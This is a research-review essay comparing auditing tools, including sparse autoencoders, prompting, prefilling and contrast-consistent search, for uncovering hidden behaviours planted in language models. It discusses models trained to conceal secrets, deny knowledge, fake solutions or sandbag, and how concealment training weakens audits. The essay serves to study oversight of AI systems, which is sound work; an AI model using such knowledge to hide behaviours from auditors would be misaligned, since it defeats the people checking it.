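| Summaries from Petri, a program that tests models in risky scenarios | No | 30.9% |
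| Steering toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little benefit on any type of model. The best tools were prompting techniques, but only when a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, it used the techniques badly or not at all. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without these batches of prompts, the agent never tried it.

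The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs. The SAE tool ran each model on 50 fixed, general prompts and recorded the 50 most active latents at each token. A language model then removed latents about grammar and other low-level features, along with tokens whose latents had no common theme. The agent received the same list whatever it suspected. But the batch tools accepted a hint about what to test, so the agent could follow up a promising answer with another hundred prompts. An SAE tool that let the agent choose its own prompts might have done better.

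Better prompts would not have solved every problem, though. On the model that faked its programming solutions, the SAE tool produced a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". They also found it with other tools and expect that it may narrow as agents improve. Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available even when they published, so the gap may already be smaller.

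### Why a secret may be missing from the activations

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, found the same ranking in a narrower test. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it:

- a model that gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold";
- a model that obeyed instructions written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits;
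- a model that gave advice suited to a user of one gender.

A smaller language model then acted as the auditor. It saw the output of one technique and had to guess the secret.

An SAE produces too many active latents for a small auditor to read, so the researchers ranked them with the formula

score = (average activity on the chosen tokens) × log(1/d)

where d is the share of all tokens on which the latent is active. A latent for women's clothing with an average activity of 2 that is active on one token in 1,000 scores about 13.8, using natural logarithms. A latent with an average activity of 10 that is active on half of all tokens scores only about 6.9, because something active so often says little about this particular model.

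On ordinary prompts, the SAE and the logit lens usually helped the auditor. The logit lens is a simpler technique that converts activations from a middle layer directly into the words they make likely. The researchers repeated the test with activations from the original models, before the training that planted the secrets. These activations didn't help the auditor, or misled it, except with Base64, some of which the original model could already decode. The auditor was therefore benefiting from real traces of the secrets.

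When the auditor's prompts asked about the secret directly, techniques that used the model's internals still helped, but prompting worked much better. Prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer for it (such as "My secret is:"), revealed the user's gender and the coded instructions more than 90% of the time. So did having the model write the user's side of the conversation. Almost nothing revealed the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that particular English word, but asking for it in another language helped.

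Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker results from internals by noting that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret. The secret may then be absent from the activations, so no dictionary can find it there. The same could have happened in AuditBench, where 50 general prompts may not have led a model with unusual views on AI law to represent those views.

In an earlier draft of the paper, techniques based on model internals looked much better on the secret-word model. For that draft, the researchers trained the secret-word and gender models only on data related to the secret, and the models' activations were biased toward it whatever the prompt. The effect mostly disappeared when they added ten times as much unrelated chat. Minder and colleagues found the same weakness in narrowly fine-tuned models, and it could easily have produced a false success for SAEs.

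### Audits in which SAEs did better

SAEs had one clear success in AuditBench. One of the models trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. The auditing agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool, which listed latents for AI governance and criticism of government.

If the SAE made no difference, at least eight of those nine successes would fall on its side by chance in about one of every 130 comparisons. That is fairly strong evidence for a single model, but Sheshadri and colleagues picked this example from 56. They had also used this model, among others, to adjust the SAE tool's filters. The relevant latents make luck a less likely explanation, but the SAE was not needed even here, because two of the batch prompting tools found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. Activation oracles, which are language models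 trained to answer questions about another model's activations, found it in 14.

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, tried to make the unusual latents easier to spot. They trained one dictionary on four models together, much like a crosscoder, and then used it to rebuild the activations of a fifth. For an activation h in the new model, the part that the shared dictionary misses is

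r = h − ĥ

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. They trained a second, smaller SAE on r alone. Anything common to all the models should mostly end up in ĥ, which leaves the second SAE to represent what is peculiar to the new one.

They planted three objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert named Lunaria Mousse, in versions of Mistral and Qwen. They then ranked each version's latents by how much more active the latents were on answers that showed the objective than on answers that did not. A latent for the planted objective ranked first every time. On Mistral, by comparison, the highest-ranked relevant latent was 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder.

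This improves on other dictionaries, though a patient auditor who reads the first 20 latents would find the objective with any of the three. The larger problem is that Wu and Che tested the method on answers that already revealed the objective. Every answer in the first group promoted the dessert or one of the other planted causes, and none in the second group did, so a person reading them would have noticed the mousse. The experiment shows that the method can locate a known objective inside a model, but an auditor who can already sort answers by whether they promote the objective has little left to discover. The method also can't flag a fault that all the reference models share, because the fault would count as normal in the shared dictionary.

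The best comparison with a simple baseline comes from image generators. Developers sometimes edit a generator so that it no longer draws a certain thing, such as nudity or a copyrighted character. They usually test the edit by requesting the forbidden image, but a model that passes might still be able to draw it under other conditions. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, used SAEs to look for this hidden ability in versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

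They trained the SAEs on the original generator and showed it pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog in the same street. They then scored each latent with

V = A × (1 − R)

where A measures how strongly and consistently the latent responded to the concept in the original model, and R is the share of that response that survived the edit. A latent with an A of 3 and an R of 0.2 scores 2.4, while one that survived completely scores 0. The researchers took the 30 latents selected this way, added their original response to the edited model's activations, and checked whether the concept returned.

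The table gives the share of images in which an automatic detector found the concept again, averaged over 67 combinations of concept and editing method.

| Direction added | All | Objects | Artistic styles | Copyrighted content | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected SAE latents | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
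| Weights of a linear probe | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Random latents | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

These results don't fit the rule that SAEs lose when the concept is known in advance. The auditor named every concept, yet the SAE did twice as well overall as subtracting averages, the simple method that had beaten SAEs at detection in AxBench, and did worse only on artistic styles. However, the researchers chose the intervention strength to suit the SAE latents and then applied a change of the same size with the other directions, which might have done better at different strengths.

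Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory because they had seen some of the test images before finalizing the design. In a fresh test on one edited model, with the method fixed beforehand, the SAE latents restored cats in 7 of 48 images (15%), compared with 76% in the exploratory results for the same concept and editing method. Random latents restored none. On a newer generator edited to forget English springer spaniels, the SAE latents succeeded in 11 of 48 images and random ones in 8, so most of the effect did not depend on which latents the researchers chose.

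A successful restoration is also hard to interpret, because the added direction comes from the original model and can produce a cat even when the prompt doesn't mention one. Restoring the cat shows that the edited generator can still turn the right internal signal into a cat, but not how much information about cats it retained on its own. That ability alone may count as a fault for a developer worried about people who can tamper with a model's activations.

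### Audits by the developers themselves

AI companies audit their own models before release, and some use SAEs to do it. This is weak evidence that SAEs matter, because a company that has already trained one can add it to an audit with little extra work, and may report an interesting latent whether or not it affected the conclusion. Stronger evidence would be a finding that the audit would have missed without the SAE.

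Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes close to this for interpretability in general, because misaligned behaviour appeared only after researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. But SAEs did no better there than a direction computed from one pair of prompts, so Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion without them.

The case for OpenAI's "toxic persona" latent is stronger, because it sometimes revealed a problem before tests of the model's answers did. A developer could monitor such a latent during training as an early warning. But it would detect only faults that involve this persona, and the researchers did not test a simpler direction, which might have given the same warning.

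### If models become better at concealment

Defenders of SAEs can accept all these results and reply that prompting will not always be enough. A few supplied words can easily trick today's test models into revealing what they hide, but a more capable model might not reveal it under any prompt. A member of DeepMind's team made a similar argument for continuing interpretability research. Although this is a prediction about future models, researchers can start testing it now. If it is right, tools that use a model's internals should improve relative to tools that don't as models conceal more.

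AuditBench allows a rough check because it has two levels of concealment. On models trained on documents, the five tools that used model internals averaged 6.7 percentage points above chat alone when the training against confession was weaker, and 3.5 points below it when that training was stronger. On models trained on conversations, the tools also did worse than chat alone under the stronger training.

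The effect on prompting depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On the models trained on documents, the stronger concealment lowered the best prompting tool's success rate only slightly, from 86.6% to 82.6%. On the models trained on conversations, clever prompting had helped only modestly before, and most of that benefit disappeared. No tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points on those models. Only this second group supports the defenders' premise, and even there the tools that used internals did not take the place of prompting. The explanation Cywiński and colleagues gave for their own results, that a model that has learned to avoid a subject may represent it less often, may also apply here.

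AuditBench's two levels of training against confession poorly imitate a model that deliberately deceives its auditors. Its models' hidden behaviours also appear in their answers under the right conditions, which gives prompting an advantage. Examining a model's internals should matter more when a fault leaves no visible sign. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities, may be such a fault, because the answers may look like those of a weaker model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. That game is better evidence than anything in AuditBench that auditors sometimes need more than a model's answers, though it does not show that a sparse autoencoder would have identified the models.

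Even if auditors come to depend on a model's internals, they will have other ways to read them. In AuditBench, activation oracles beat chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours, while SAEs gave little benefit. AuditBench did not test the average difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, but the agents Minder and colleagues tested did very well using only that. An auditor who has the original model could try it first.

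Many auditors could not use any of these tools. Cywiński and colleagues point out that outside auditors generally have only black-box access to models before release. If concealment does improve, those auditors will need access to activations before the choice between an SAE and its rivals matters to them.

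## What survived of contrast-consistent search: the contrast pairs

Later work kept mainly the way contrast-consistent search (CCS) prepares its data, as contrast pairs, whereas researchers who use SAEs for audits or model diffing still use the whole SAE method. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) combined these pairs with a search for a direction that classifies the two texts in each pair as opposites. If later methods kept only the pairs, their success is weak evidence for the search, which gave CCS its name.

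### How the method works

CCS starts from yes-or-no questions. The researcher turns each one into a contrast pair, with a "Yes" text and a "No" text, then runs the model on both and saves the activations at the last token. One text in each pair is true (the "Yes" text for "Are cats mammals?", the "No" text for "Is 22 + 59 = 237?"), but CCS gets no labels showing which one.

The two texts in a pair differ in both their last word and their truth. CCS removes the effect of the word by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. In this invented example, each activation has two numbers, where the first depends on the last word and the second on whether the text is true.

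| Text | Activation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | (5, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |

CCS then trains a linear probe that turns each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true. Call this p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training lowers the average, over all questions, of

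(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could make this term zero by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises it unless at least one probability is close to zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
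| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

A probe that gives the same answer to everything does best with 0.4, for a loss of 0.20.

To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The first row gives 0.85, which means "Yes", and the second gives 0.15, which means "No". The two rows have equal losses, so CCS can sort answers into two groups but can't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling was more accurate on the test questions. They also described a way to identify the true group without labels. If two statements fall into opposite groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The group that contains the joined statement must be the false one.

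### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets covering film reviews, news topics, common sense and other subjects. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, and 83.7% for a supervised probe.

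The experiment closest to the main aim tried to make a model's answers less accurate without changing the knowledge encoded in it. The researchers began each prompt with absurd answers to other questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This had little effect on most of the models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

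CCS was evidently not just copying the model's output. But the researchers found that correct answers at the start of the prompt had about the same effect as absurd ones, so the effect on UnifiedQA may have come from the unfamiliar format. They did not test a model that was deliberately lying, and knew of no existing test of one.

### What the probe had found

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger checked how much of the accuracy came from training the probe. Untrained probes with random weights averaged about 75% on some easy datasets. This is partly because the scoring reverses all of a probe's answers when fewer than half are right, so no probe can score below 50%.

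Burns replied that CCS was still far better in these cases, since raising accuracy from 75% to 95% removes four-fifths of the errors. He also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Both points are reasonable, but he agreed with Roger that future work should compare CCS with random probes rather than with guessing.

Roger also measured the CCS loss on questions the probe had not seen in training. It was sometimes above 0.20, the loss a probe would get by answering 0.4 every time. The probes often rated both texts in a pair as true, or both as false, but usually gave the right one a higher probability, so their final answers were still good. Burns answered that he saw CCS as a way of clustering and cared more about accuracy than about the loss. This defends the accuracy figures but somewhat weakens the argument for CCS, because consistency was the reason to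 think the probe had found truth and not some other useful feature.

The two also disagreed about what it meant that Roger had found twenty or more directions with similar accuracy. When Roger removed the CCS direction from UnifiedQA's activations and trained a new probe, accuracy fell only from 92% to 91%. He then removed a different direction, the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, and the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%.

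Roger gave a simple example in the discussion that shows how this can happen. Suppose every true statement has the activation (1, 1) and every false one (−1, −1). Either number alone classifies them perfectly, and the two directions are at right angles. Removing the first number leaves the second, which works just as well. But removing the diagonal direction, along which both numbers change together, turns every activation into (0, 0).

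Burns took the result as a sign that the model has, in effect, one truth-like feature, and that Roger's probes may all sort statements into the same two groups. If so, having twenty directions would matter little to someone who only wants answers. It would still matter to someone who wants to remove the feature and see how the model behaves without it, and Burns agreed that CCS was unsuitable for such experiments. He also agreed that nobody yet knew whether the feature corresponded to the model's beliefs.

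### Why consistency is not enough

Twenty probes that all give the right answers are less of a problem than a probe that satisfies CCS and gives the wrong ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that such probes exist for any yes-or-no property of a question. Take the property of having an even number of letters, and let h be 1 if a question has it and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that answers p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

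(h + (1 − h) − 1)² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

This is the lowest possible loss, even though the probe only counts letters. A second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected version of the loss, extends this result to probes whose outputs are less than certain. As the first two rows of the loss table show, swapping p⁺ and p⁻ reverses the answer without changing the loss, and this works for any selection of questions.

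Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems show only that bad probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to represent some of them, such as one that counts letters, and training may not find the ones it can represent. What CCS finds in practice depends on which features stand out in the activations, and only experiments can show that.

The researchers therefore added distractions to the prompts and trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points. In the first experiment, they used probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50% for CCS and for two simpler methods that also use no labels. The simpler methods and many of the CCS probes had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" instead.

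A more realistic distraction was the opinion of Alice, a character described in the prompt as an expert whom everyone copies. Her opinion of the review, positive or negative, was chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but predicted the review's actual sentiment poorly. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

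In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice answering earlier questions about topics, always getting companies wrong because she disliked capitalism, but it didn't give her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer about companies, while doing well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the right answer about companies.

These failures involve the contrast pairs as well as the loss. Both texts in a pair contained the same opinion from Alice, but only one gave an answer that agreed with her. The pair therefore differed in agreement with Alice as well as in truth, and agreement was more prominent. (Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected only whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice.) A contrast pair is supposed to differ only in the property of interest, but a researcher can't guarantee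 that without knowing what else the model represents.

A supervised probe trained on the same activations did well in all the experiments, so the pairs still contained the right answer, and the difficulty was finding it without labels. That would be easier if Burns were right that a model has only a few truth-like features. Farquhar and colleagues think there may be many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text.

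### Simpler methods on the same pairs

Burns and colleagues had themselves tried replacing the search. For each question, they subtracted the normalised "No" activation from the "Yes" one, then looked for a direction that split these differences into two groups. In one version, they used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction of greatest variation. In the other, they looked for a direction along which the differences formed two tight clusters. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

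| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Two tight clusters | 62.6 | 76.8 | 60.7 | 69.7 | 79.3 | 69.8 |
| PCA | 64.6 | 76.5 | 59.9 | 66.7 | 78.3 | 69.2 |
| Model's own answers, adjusted | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| Supervised probe | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

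Scott Emmons drew attention to these figures in 2023. According to Farquhar and colleagues, he argued that the simpler methods are 97% to 98% as effective as CCS, so the contrast pairs and standard techniques may account for much of CCS's performance. Farquhar and colleagues largely agreed after their own experiments, in which CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two unrelated methods of equal accuracy would.

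Guessing would get about half of the answers right, so it is fairer to compare how far each method gets above 50%, which makes the gap look slightly larger. CCS gained 21.2 points, clustering 19.8 and PCA 19.2, so the simpler methods achieved 93% and 91% of CCS's gain. Although CCS also had a clear lead over PCA on T5, and a very large one on the model that Burns and colleagues left out of the averages (77.6% against 58.9%), most of the accuracy did not depend on the new loss.

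The mathematics explains why. For a given direction, let X be the score of a "Yes" text and Y the score of the matching "No" text. PCA chooses the direction that makes the variance of X − Y as large as possible. In general,

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if X and Y tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Normalisation has already made the averages of X and Y zero. The variance of X is then just the average of X², written E[X²], and the covariance is the average of XY. This gives

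Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. The table shows how much different pairs of scores contribute.

| X | Y | X² + Y² | −2XY | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
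| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

A direction does well only if it gives the two texts in a contrast pair confident and opposite scores, which the CCS loss also requires. PCA on the differences within contrast pairs builds consistency into the calculation by subtracting one side from the other. Farquhar and colleagues write that PCA ignores the consistency structure "entirely", which is not true of this version.

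The similar accuracy of CCS and PCA therefore shows that researchers can get most of the benefit of consistency without the special loss, not that consistency is useless. "Banana" and "Shed" misled PCA as easily as CCS because both methods search for confident opposites, which many features can supply.

These comparisons also do not isolate what the pairs contribute, because every method that searched the activations used them. Movva and colleagues tested their pipeline by replacing only the SAE. The equivalent test here would keep PCA and replace the contrast pairs with other texts.

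### Contrast pairs in representation engineering

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) includes something close to that test. Representation engineering, the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended, has two parts. Reading finds a direction for a concept such as honesty, and control uses such directions to change what the model does.

To read a concept from a model's activations, Zou and colleagues put each text into a template that refers to the concept, such as "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer". They pair the texts, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and apply PCA to the differences. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough. The first principal component becomes the "reading vector", and its dot product with a new activation measures how much of the concept is present.

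This resembles the PCA version of CCS, except that the pairs can be matched much more loosely. Zou and colleagues report that pairing works better when the two texts differ only in the concept, but that pairing unrelated texts at random often gave satisfactory results. The template may explain this, because it directs the model's attention to the concept whatever the text. The random-pair results suggest that carefully matched pairs like those in CCS are helpful but not essential.

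Matching is stricter when the researchers study a process, such as lying. They give the model the same statement twice, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a dishonest one, and compare the activations at each token of the statement. They also reverse the sign of every other difference before applying PCA. PCA measures variation around an average, so it might otherwise miss a difference that always points the same way. CCS doesn't need this step because the true answer is sometimes "Yes" and sometimes "No", so its differences already point both ways.

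On six datasets, the reading vectors averaged 82% accuracy and CCS averaged 69%, both with a version of DeBERTa. PCA is unlikely to explain the lead, because it did slightly worse than CCS when Burns and colleagues tried both on the same pairs with DeBERTa. Zou and colleagues took the CCS scores from the original paper but used their own templates, and they read the activation at the word naming the concept, whereas CCS had used the last token. The comparison suggests that the choice of prompt and token matters more than the choice between PCA and the CCS loss.

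To steer the model, the researchers ran it on the same input with two opposite prompts and added the difference between the activations, which they call a contrast vector. The contrast vector steered the model much better than a fixed reading vector because it adapts to the input. But it requires extra runs of the model for every response, so they also trained small additions to the model to imitate its effect. These techniques raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over the model's ordinary answers.

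Reusing the contrast pairs preserved some of the weaknesses of CCS. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of runs did much worse than average when the sampled texts shared a superficial feature and PCA picked that up instead of the intended one. The "Banana" and "Shed" experiments exposed the same fault in CCS.

They also tested what happens when a user suggests an answer, much as Alice did. On TruthfulQA, the suggestion cut the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model's reading vector from 49.7% to 37.8%. When they asked the same model directly, its accuracy fell by about as much, from 50.3% to 39.5%. But when they took the activation from the middle of the word "truthfulness" in the template instead of the last token, the reading vector's accuracy was 50.6% with or without the suggestion. This improvement came from the prompt and the choice of token, and the search stayed the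 same.

### What came from CCS and what was older

By 2025, contrasting inputs had become part of how people defined representation engineering. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes it as stimulating a network with "contrasting pairs of inputs" to identify differences in concepts. Anthropic used such a pair of prompts to compute its test-awareness direction in 2025, and Shi and colleagues used cat-and-dog prompts to choose SAE latents in 2026.

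The idea of subtracting paired examples is older than CCS. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the word embedding of "he" from that of "she", "son" from "daughter", and so on for ten pairs, then applied PCA to the differences to find a direction for gender. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues call their PCA version "similar in spirit" to this work, except that theirs needs no labels.

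That exception is the main novelty of the pairs in CCS. Burns and colleagues did not need to know which answer in each pair was true, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues knew which word in each pair was female. The table compares later methods by whether they need this kind of knowledge.

| Use | The two sides of a pair | Does the researcher know which side has the property? |
|---|---|---|
| Gender in word embeddings (2016) | "She" and "he" | Yes |
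| CCS (2022) | A question answered "Yes" and "No" | No |
| Reading a concept in representation engineering (2023) | Two texts, often paired at random | Not necessarily |
| Reading honesty in representation engineering (2023) | One statement after an "honest" and a "dishonest" prompt | Yes |
| Suppressing test awareness (2025) | Two contrasting prompts | Yes |
| Checking edited image generators (2026) | One scene with a cat and with a dog | Yes |

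In most of the later uses, the researcher writes the property into one side of the pair and so supplies a label. These uses have more in common with the gender pairs of 2016 than with CCS. Only concept reading still tries to do without labels, which Zou and colleagues avoided by default. They thought avoiding labels might matter for extracting knowledge beyond what humans know, which is close to the original purpose of CCS.

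Zou and colleagues cite CCS for finding representations of truthfulness by enforcing logical consistency. When they discuss using differences between activations to capture and steer concepts, they cite Alex Turner and colleagues, whose 2023 method added such differences to a model's activations. They cite Bolukbasi and colleagues separately, for finding gender bias in word embeddings. Citations are an imperfect record of influence, and CCS may well have encouraged people to try contrast pairs, but nothing in these papers shows that the later methods depended on it.

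### Whether the pairs vindicate the method

A defender of CCS can fairly say that its critics still saw a possible use for the contrast pairs. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that existing methods without labels are insufficient for discovering what a model knows, but that contrastive activations "may still serve as a useful interpretability tool". The pairs were also useful in the original paper, where a standard technique applied to them beat the models' own answers on average.

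This is a good reason to keep using contrast pairs, but weak evidence for CCS as a whole. If researchers would probably have subtracted paired activations anyway, the fact that it works should not raise anyone's opinion of CCS very much. CCS deserves more credit for showing that pairs can be useful without labels. But the method also failed because it had no labels, and so could not distinguish truth from Alice's opinion.

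The successful uses avoid this problem by changing the task. A researcher who tells a model to be honest and then dishonest knows which instruction produced each activation, and can find a direction for the difference without relying on consistency. This doesn't help when no human knows the answer to a question, because nobody can say which side of the pair is true. The direction also may not represent what the model believes, because a model pretending to be dishonest may represent the role it is playing.

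Showing that CCS succeeds at its original task would require a different experiment. Researchers would choose questions whose answers they did not know, include a character with mistaken opinions in the prompts, and record the method's answers before finding out the truth. If CCS gave the right answers and PCA on the same pairs gave the character's, the special loss would have been useful. In the experiment with Alice and the companies, CCS gave Alice's opinion instead of the right answer.

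## Contrast-consistent search as a method to compare against

Researchers who want true answers from a model without using labels still use contrast-consistent search (CCS) as a baseline for their own methods. A new method has to do better than CCS, and researchers also test it for CCS's known failures.

Researchers use strong baselines because they are hard to beat. They use diagnostic baselines, which may be easier to beat, because these fail in a known way that helps explain the failures of other methods. They use conventional baselines because earlier papers did, which makes results easier to compare over the years, but beating one is weak evidence that a new method is good.

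In the original tests, principal component analysis (PCA) on the same contrast pairs came within two percentage points of CCS on average. Someone who already runs PCA therefore learns little from adding CCS, unless the two fail in different cases.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. For example, when the prompt named Bob, the models accepted a sum as correct if its first digit was one too high. They tested eight models on 12 sets of questions, then checked whether probes could find the right answer while a model was giving Bob's answer.

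In the main test, they trained each probe on Alice's easy questions and tried it on Bob's hard ones. The score was

(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor of 0.53 came from a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling of 0.87 came from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. A score of 0.54 therefore means an AUROC of about 0.71.

| Probe on contrast pairs | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
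|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, with labels | 0.75 | – |
| Difference between averages, with labels | 0.72 | – |
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.36 |

CCS was not a strong baseline here. It tied with PCA on average and did clearly worse than methods that use labels. The right-hand column is closer to the intended use of CCS, where nobody first has to sort reliable prompts from unreliable ones. CCS did much worse than PCA in that column. Mallen and colleagues conclude that neither method benefits directly from not using labels.

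They did find one merit in both CCS and PCA, which rarely switched to Bob's answers in his prompts. Probes trained with labels sometimes did, depending on the layer. Rarely switching is a useful target for later methods, but testing PCA alone would have shown this.

CCS and PCA were both sensitive to the wording of the prompts. With one fixed template, CCS scored 0.67 on the model Mistral 7B and PCA scored 0.59. With a mixture of templates, their scores fell to −0.01 and 0.06, while logistic regression on the same pairs fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. As in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the problem was searching the pairs without labels. A diagnostic baseline is meant to help locate such problems, although again either CCS or PCA alone would have been enough.

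### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, describe CCS as one of the most representative earlier attempts at their own goal, and Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, is among them. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), doesn't look for a direction in the activations. It looks for a set of labels for a whole dataset, and then fine-tunes the model on them. It scores a set of labels as

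U = αP − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from the other labelled examples. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to the labels. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both labelled true, and α sets the balance between P and I.

The search starts with a few random labels, often eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, has the model label it based on the other labeled examples, repairs any contradictions and uses the score to decide whether to keep the change. Because the labels are words in a prompt, the model's understanding of "true" also helps determine which group is the true one, help that CCS does not have.

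The table compares the accuracy of CCS and ICM, in per cent, with that of fine-tuning on labels supplied from outside.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

Wen and colleagues gave CCS its best layer and the more accurate of its two possible labellings, so ICM's lead doesn't come from careless tuning of CCS. But CCS was close to chance on Alpaca, so beating it there proves little. ICM also fine-tunes the whole model, while CCS trains only a small probe. The paper doesn't include a probe trained with labels, which would have shown how much of the gap comes from that difference. The comparison with supplied labels is much better evidence for ICM than the comparison with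 CCS, which the paper includes mostly by convention.

The known failure of CCS should have been a more useful comparison than its scores. Farquhar and colleagues had shown that features other than truth, such as a character's opinion, can satisfy its consistency requirement. Wen and colleagues say they address this by requiring the labels to predict one another. It is hard to see why that would be enough, because labels that copied a character's opinion throughout would also be consistent, and a model that had learned the pattern could predict each of them from the rest.

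"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" reports no test of ICM on prompts with a distracting opinion. It does report a test on pairs of poems in which the "better" one always mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. The researchers expected this, since nothing in the prompt revealed the preference. The result also suggests that ICM finds whichever concept is natural to the model for the task, which need not be the right one.

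### Three harder tests

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) turned the old failure into a test for a wider range of methods. It compared CCS with PCA on contrast pairs, random probes, probes trained on easier questions with labels, and several kinds of prompting. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels some examples, and those labels go into the next prompt, repeatedly. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that this produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute, so it is a reasonable stand-in for ICM.

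The first test added distractions to maths problems. Each prompt showed a correct and an incorrect solution, and a professor endorsed one at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the distraction was instead altered punctuation in one solution, most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and a change of tense usually changed accuracy by less than 2 points.

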